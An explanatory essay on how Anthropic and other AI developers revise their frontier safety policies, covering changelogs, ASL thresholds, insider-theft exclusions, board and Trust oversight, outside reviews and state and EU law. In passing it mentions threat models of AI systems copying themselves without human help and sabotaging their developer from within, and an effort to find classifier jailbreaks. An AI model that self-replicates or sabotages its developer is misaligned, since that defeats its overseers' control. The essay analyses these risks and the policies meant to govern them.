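A policy's exact wording helps outsiders only if they can see when the company changes it. Anthropic has the fullest public record of changes. It has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, each with an effective date, and the latest ends with a changelog for all of them. That version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Zinner still linked to it as the company's policy in mid-November.

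Anthropic publishes redlines, copies that mark every altered word, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. There are none for 2.0 or 3.0, which made the largest changes, so readers have to compare the full texts themselves or trust Anthropic's summaries. The company took almost 13 months to make its first revision. After the rewrite of February 2026, it made four more revisions in 134 days.

### Kinds of change

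Anthropic's revisions contain four kinds of change, often several in one version.

| Kind of change | Date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | April 2026 | Anthropic confirms that it may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| New threshold | March 2025 | Anthropic adds a level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction |
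| Relaxed requirement | October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggers ASL-3 safeguards automatically |
| Change of structure | October 2024 | "ASL" (AI Safety Level) now means only a set of safeguards, where it had also meant a class of models |

Anthropic explained in its changelog why it had relaxed the requirement. It had chosen self-copying as a trigger in 2023, while still working out which threats mattered, and later decided that the levels of ability it first considered did not call for ASL-3. It still promised to test a model with such abilities further and to speed up work on stronger safeguards.

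A company's description of its own revision can be disputed. Anthropic called its April 2026 rewording of the acceleration threshold mostly a clarification, but the new wording changed what it takes to cross the threshold. Anthropic has also changed its practice without changing the policy's text. In 2024 it admitted that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. The next version stopped naming tests in advance, which also meant the board no longer had to approve them.

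Since 2026 Anthropic has kept its more concrete goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. When it completes or significantly changes a goal, it moves the original wording to an archive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal from February 2026 to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, before the deadline of January 1, 2027. Because the original wording remains public, readers can check whether the company made the goal easier. A broader version of the goal is among the measures Anthropic plans to take at its acceleration threshold, so Anthropic had made progress on that measure five weeks before announcing that it had met the threshold.

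### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined only the current safety level and the next one, ASL-3, because the company thought detailed rules for distant levels would soon be out of date. It compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what danger to look for next.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

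Anthropic was right about the thresholds, and it had tested Opus 4 against them. But Obsolete pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to ASL-4. Anthropic had dropped the promise of those tests on March 31, 52 days before the release. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat groups, so tying tests to numbered levels would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

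The explanation is reasonable, since a model might be very good at biology and still poor at AI research. But the new promise is weaker. The old one required Anthropic to have its next set of tests before it trained an ASL-3 model, while the new one only required it to reconsider once it upgraded. Anthropic also announced the change badly. The summary of the March revision on its website includes the new promise but not the one it replaced, which readers could find only in the policy document's changelog.

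### Which thieves must the safeguards stop?

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who steal for a capable foreign government. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Greenblatt (2025) explained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that, after the revision, the safeguards no longer had to stop an employee from stealing the weights if that employee already had access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the revision minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access or what the phrase covered. He welcomed the new safeguards but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Commentators later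 argued about whether "insiders" could include staff at the companies that run Anthropic's data centres.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Its main biological scenario involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights, which few employees could steal. For automated research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which they could do without anyone stealing the weights.

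The point about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a single employee could post the weights online and give everyone a model without classifiers. Anthropic could not undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Insider theft may be very unlikely, but Anthropic argued only that it was less likely than a jailbreak.

Saying that Anthropic made the change "quietly" is a little unfair, since it published a dated redline and an explanation. The timing is harder to defend because Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether its security would have met the old standard. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it needed the change to release Opus 4 on schedule.

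### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025, the other two leading companies revised their policies in opposite directions on persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe. OpenAI's first framework had tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In April, OpenAI took it off the list and said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

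Both companies announced and explained their changes, and either could be right. But a company's reasons for no longer tracking a danger look less conclusive when a competitor with similar models starts tracking it a few months later.

### Improve quickly, or bind in advance?

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argues that companies should release early policies and improve them quickly. AI models may gain dangerous abilities before anyone knows how to write a good policy, and companies learn which rules work mainly by trying to follow them. A company can correct a mistake in its own policy in weeks, while a legislature might need years to correct one in law. If early rules were permanent, companies would also have reason to promise very little.

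Anthropic's experience partly supports him. Its first testing schedule led to rushed work, and the company was right to change it. It has also revised its acceleration threshold twice since the rewrite, because people kept finding cases the wording did not handle well.

One objection is that a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it as the threshold approaches. A promise to wait for safeguards is easy to keep while models are weak but becomes harder when a model is almost ready for release, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to find fault with the rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust because Anthropic can change its policy at any time. He reads the current version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

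Anthropic rejects the suggestion that it can change its scaling policy "at any time". A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company has a defined revision process and follows it rigorously. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes careless or impulsive changes less likely, but it does much less to prevent a change that all the company's leaders want.

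### How to judge a revision

A revision is easier to trust if the company announced it, explained it, and made it before knowing what the old rule would require. The timing matters most when the change lowers the required protection, because a company gains no freedom by making its rules stricter at the last minute.

| Revision by Anthropic | Announced and explained? | Made before the result was known? | Lowers the protection required? |
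|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: drops the promise to have ASL-4 tests ready | In the changelog, but not in the website's summary | Doubtful, because Anthropic already thought its next models might need ASL-3 | Yes |
| May 2025: excludes more insiders | Yes, with a redline | Probably not, as activation was eight days away | Yes |
| February 2026: rewrites the policy and ends the general promise to pause | Yes, at length | Only partly, because Anthropic was already struggling to rule out its entry-level research threshold | Yes |
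| April 2026: gives the Trust more power over outside reviews | Yes, with a redline | Yes, because no pending result depended on it | No |
| July 2026: adds a second baseline to the acceleration threshold | Yes, in the changelog | Doubtful, because the August Risk Report assessed models as of a week later | Yes, because the change can only make the threshold harder to meet |

Anthropic explains its policy changes well but times them badly. Of the changes that loosened its policy, it was most open about the February rewrite. In an essay, thezvi criticises the rewrite but thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises.

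A notice period would let companies correct bad rules without loosening the rules for a decision they already face. If stricter rules had applied immediately and looser ones only after 90 days, the change that excluded more insiders would have taken effect on August 12, 2025. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Opus 4 or delay the release. The July 2026 change would have taken effect on October 6, so Anthropic would have written its August Risk Report under the April wording.

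The company would sometimes have to follow a mistaken rule for three more months, and someone would have to decide which changes loosened the policy. An outside reviewer could make that decision and waive the wait when a rule was clearly mistaken.

Anthropic says it will try to avoid making a goal in its Roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve the goal, but its rules for revising its scaling policy include no such promise.

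### Who can object inside a company

Anthropic's board has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy, but the Trust cannot veto them. Its leverage is that it elects a majority of the directors, as Fortune reported in October 2026, so it could in principle replace those who approved a bad revision. It was slow to gain that power. According to Obsolete, the Trust was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in all.

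Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes revisions to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and receives reports that the company has violated it. Anthropic tries to limit the conflict between these roles by letting staff report suspected violations to more than one person, including an executive who does not work under the officer. Staff can report anonymously, and a complaint about the officer's conduct also goes to a member of the board. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

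These channels are useful when a company breaks its policy, but less so when it relaxes the rule first, because then there is no violation to report. An employee could still object to the change, but only by disputing the leadership's judgement.

In July 2026 Anthropic also reduced the number of people guaranteed to see its full Risk Reports. It had promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff with regular security clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Everyone else with clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Both are good reasons, but Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full report.

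At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic's leadership similarly has the final say over its own company's limits.

### What outside reviewers can see

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company has followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess outcomes, so it could confirm that the board had approved excluding more insiders, but not whether that decision was wise.

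In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to review its past reports and describe significant changes in its safeguards. Its August 2026 report also lists the changes to its policy since February. Anthropic had to correct the February report as well. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains, the company had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low rather than very low. A redline would not have revealed the problem, because the policy's text had not changed.

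Outside reviewers can also track how a company changes its reports. METR (2026) published two reviews of the February report's section on automated research. One assessed the section as METR had received it, and the other accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR advised people to read the first, but they could compare the two to see how much the expected changes affected METR's opinion.

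METR could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims about a threshold, but it could not stop the company from changing the threshold. No outside reviewer has a comparable role when Anthropic revises the policy itself.

### What the law requires

Williams and Freund note that the companies' voluntary policies became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators made some of the companies' practices compulsory but let them decide most of what goes into their policies.

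California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety policy, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must not retaliate against those staff. These rules would have required an explanation for a change like the one in May 2025, but would not have prevented it. Anthropic sets itself a stricter deadline, promising to publish a revision by the day it takes effect.

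Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the duty to follow a published policy may apply only to that framework. If so, a company could put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and those that are easier to keep in the legal document, then later weaken the voluntary policy without having to justify the change to anyone.

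New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor might find a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms before the company does, but at the current rate of progress, the policies may look very different by then.

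The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on revision, though they bind only companies that sign it. For every update, a signatory must record the date, the version number, what changed and why. It must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. It must also reassess its policy every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the policy is no longer adequate.

Signatories must also keep their policies at least "state-of-the-art", which limits what a company can remove. A company that dropped a safeguard its competitors kept might fall below that standard, though the standard could weaken if they all dropped it.
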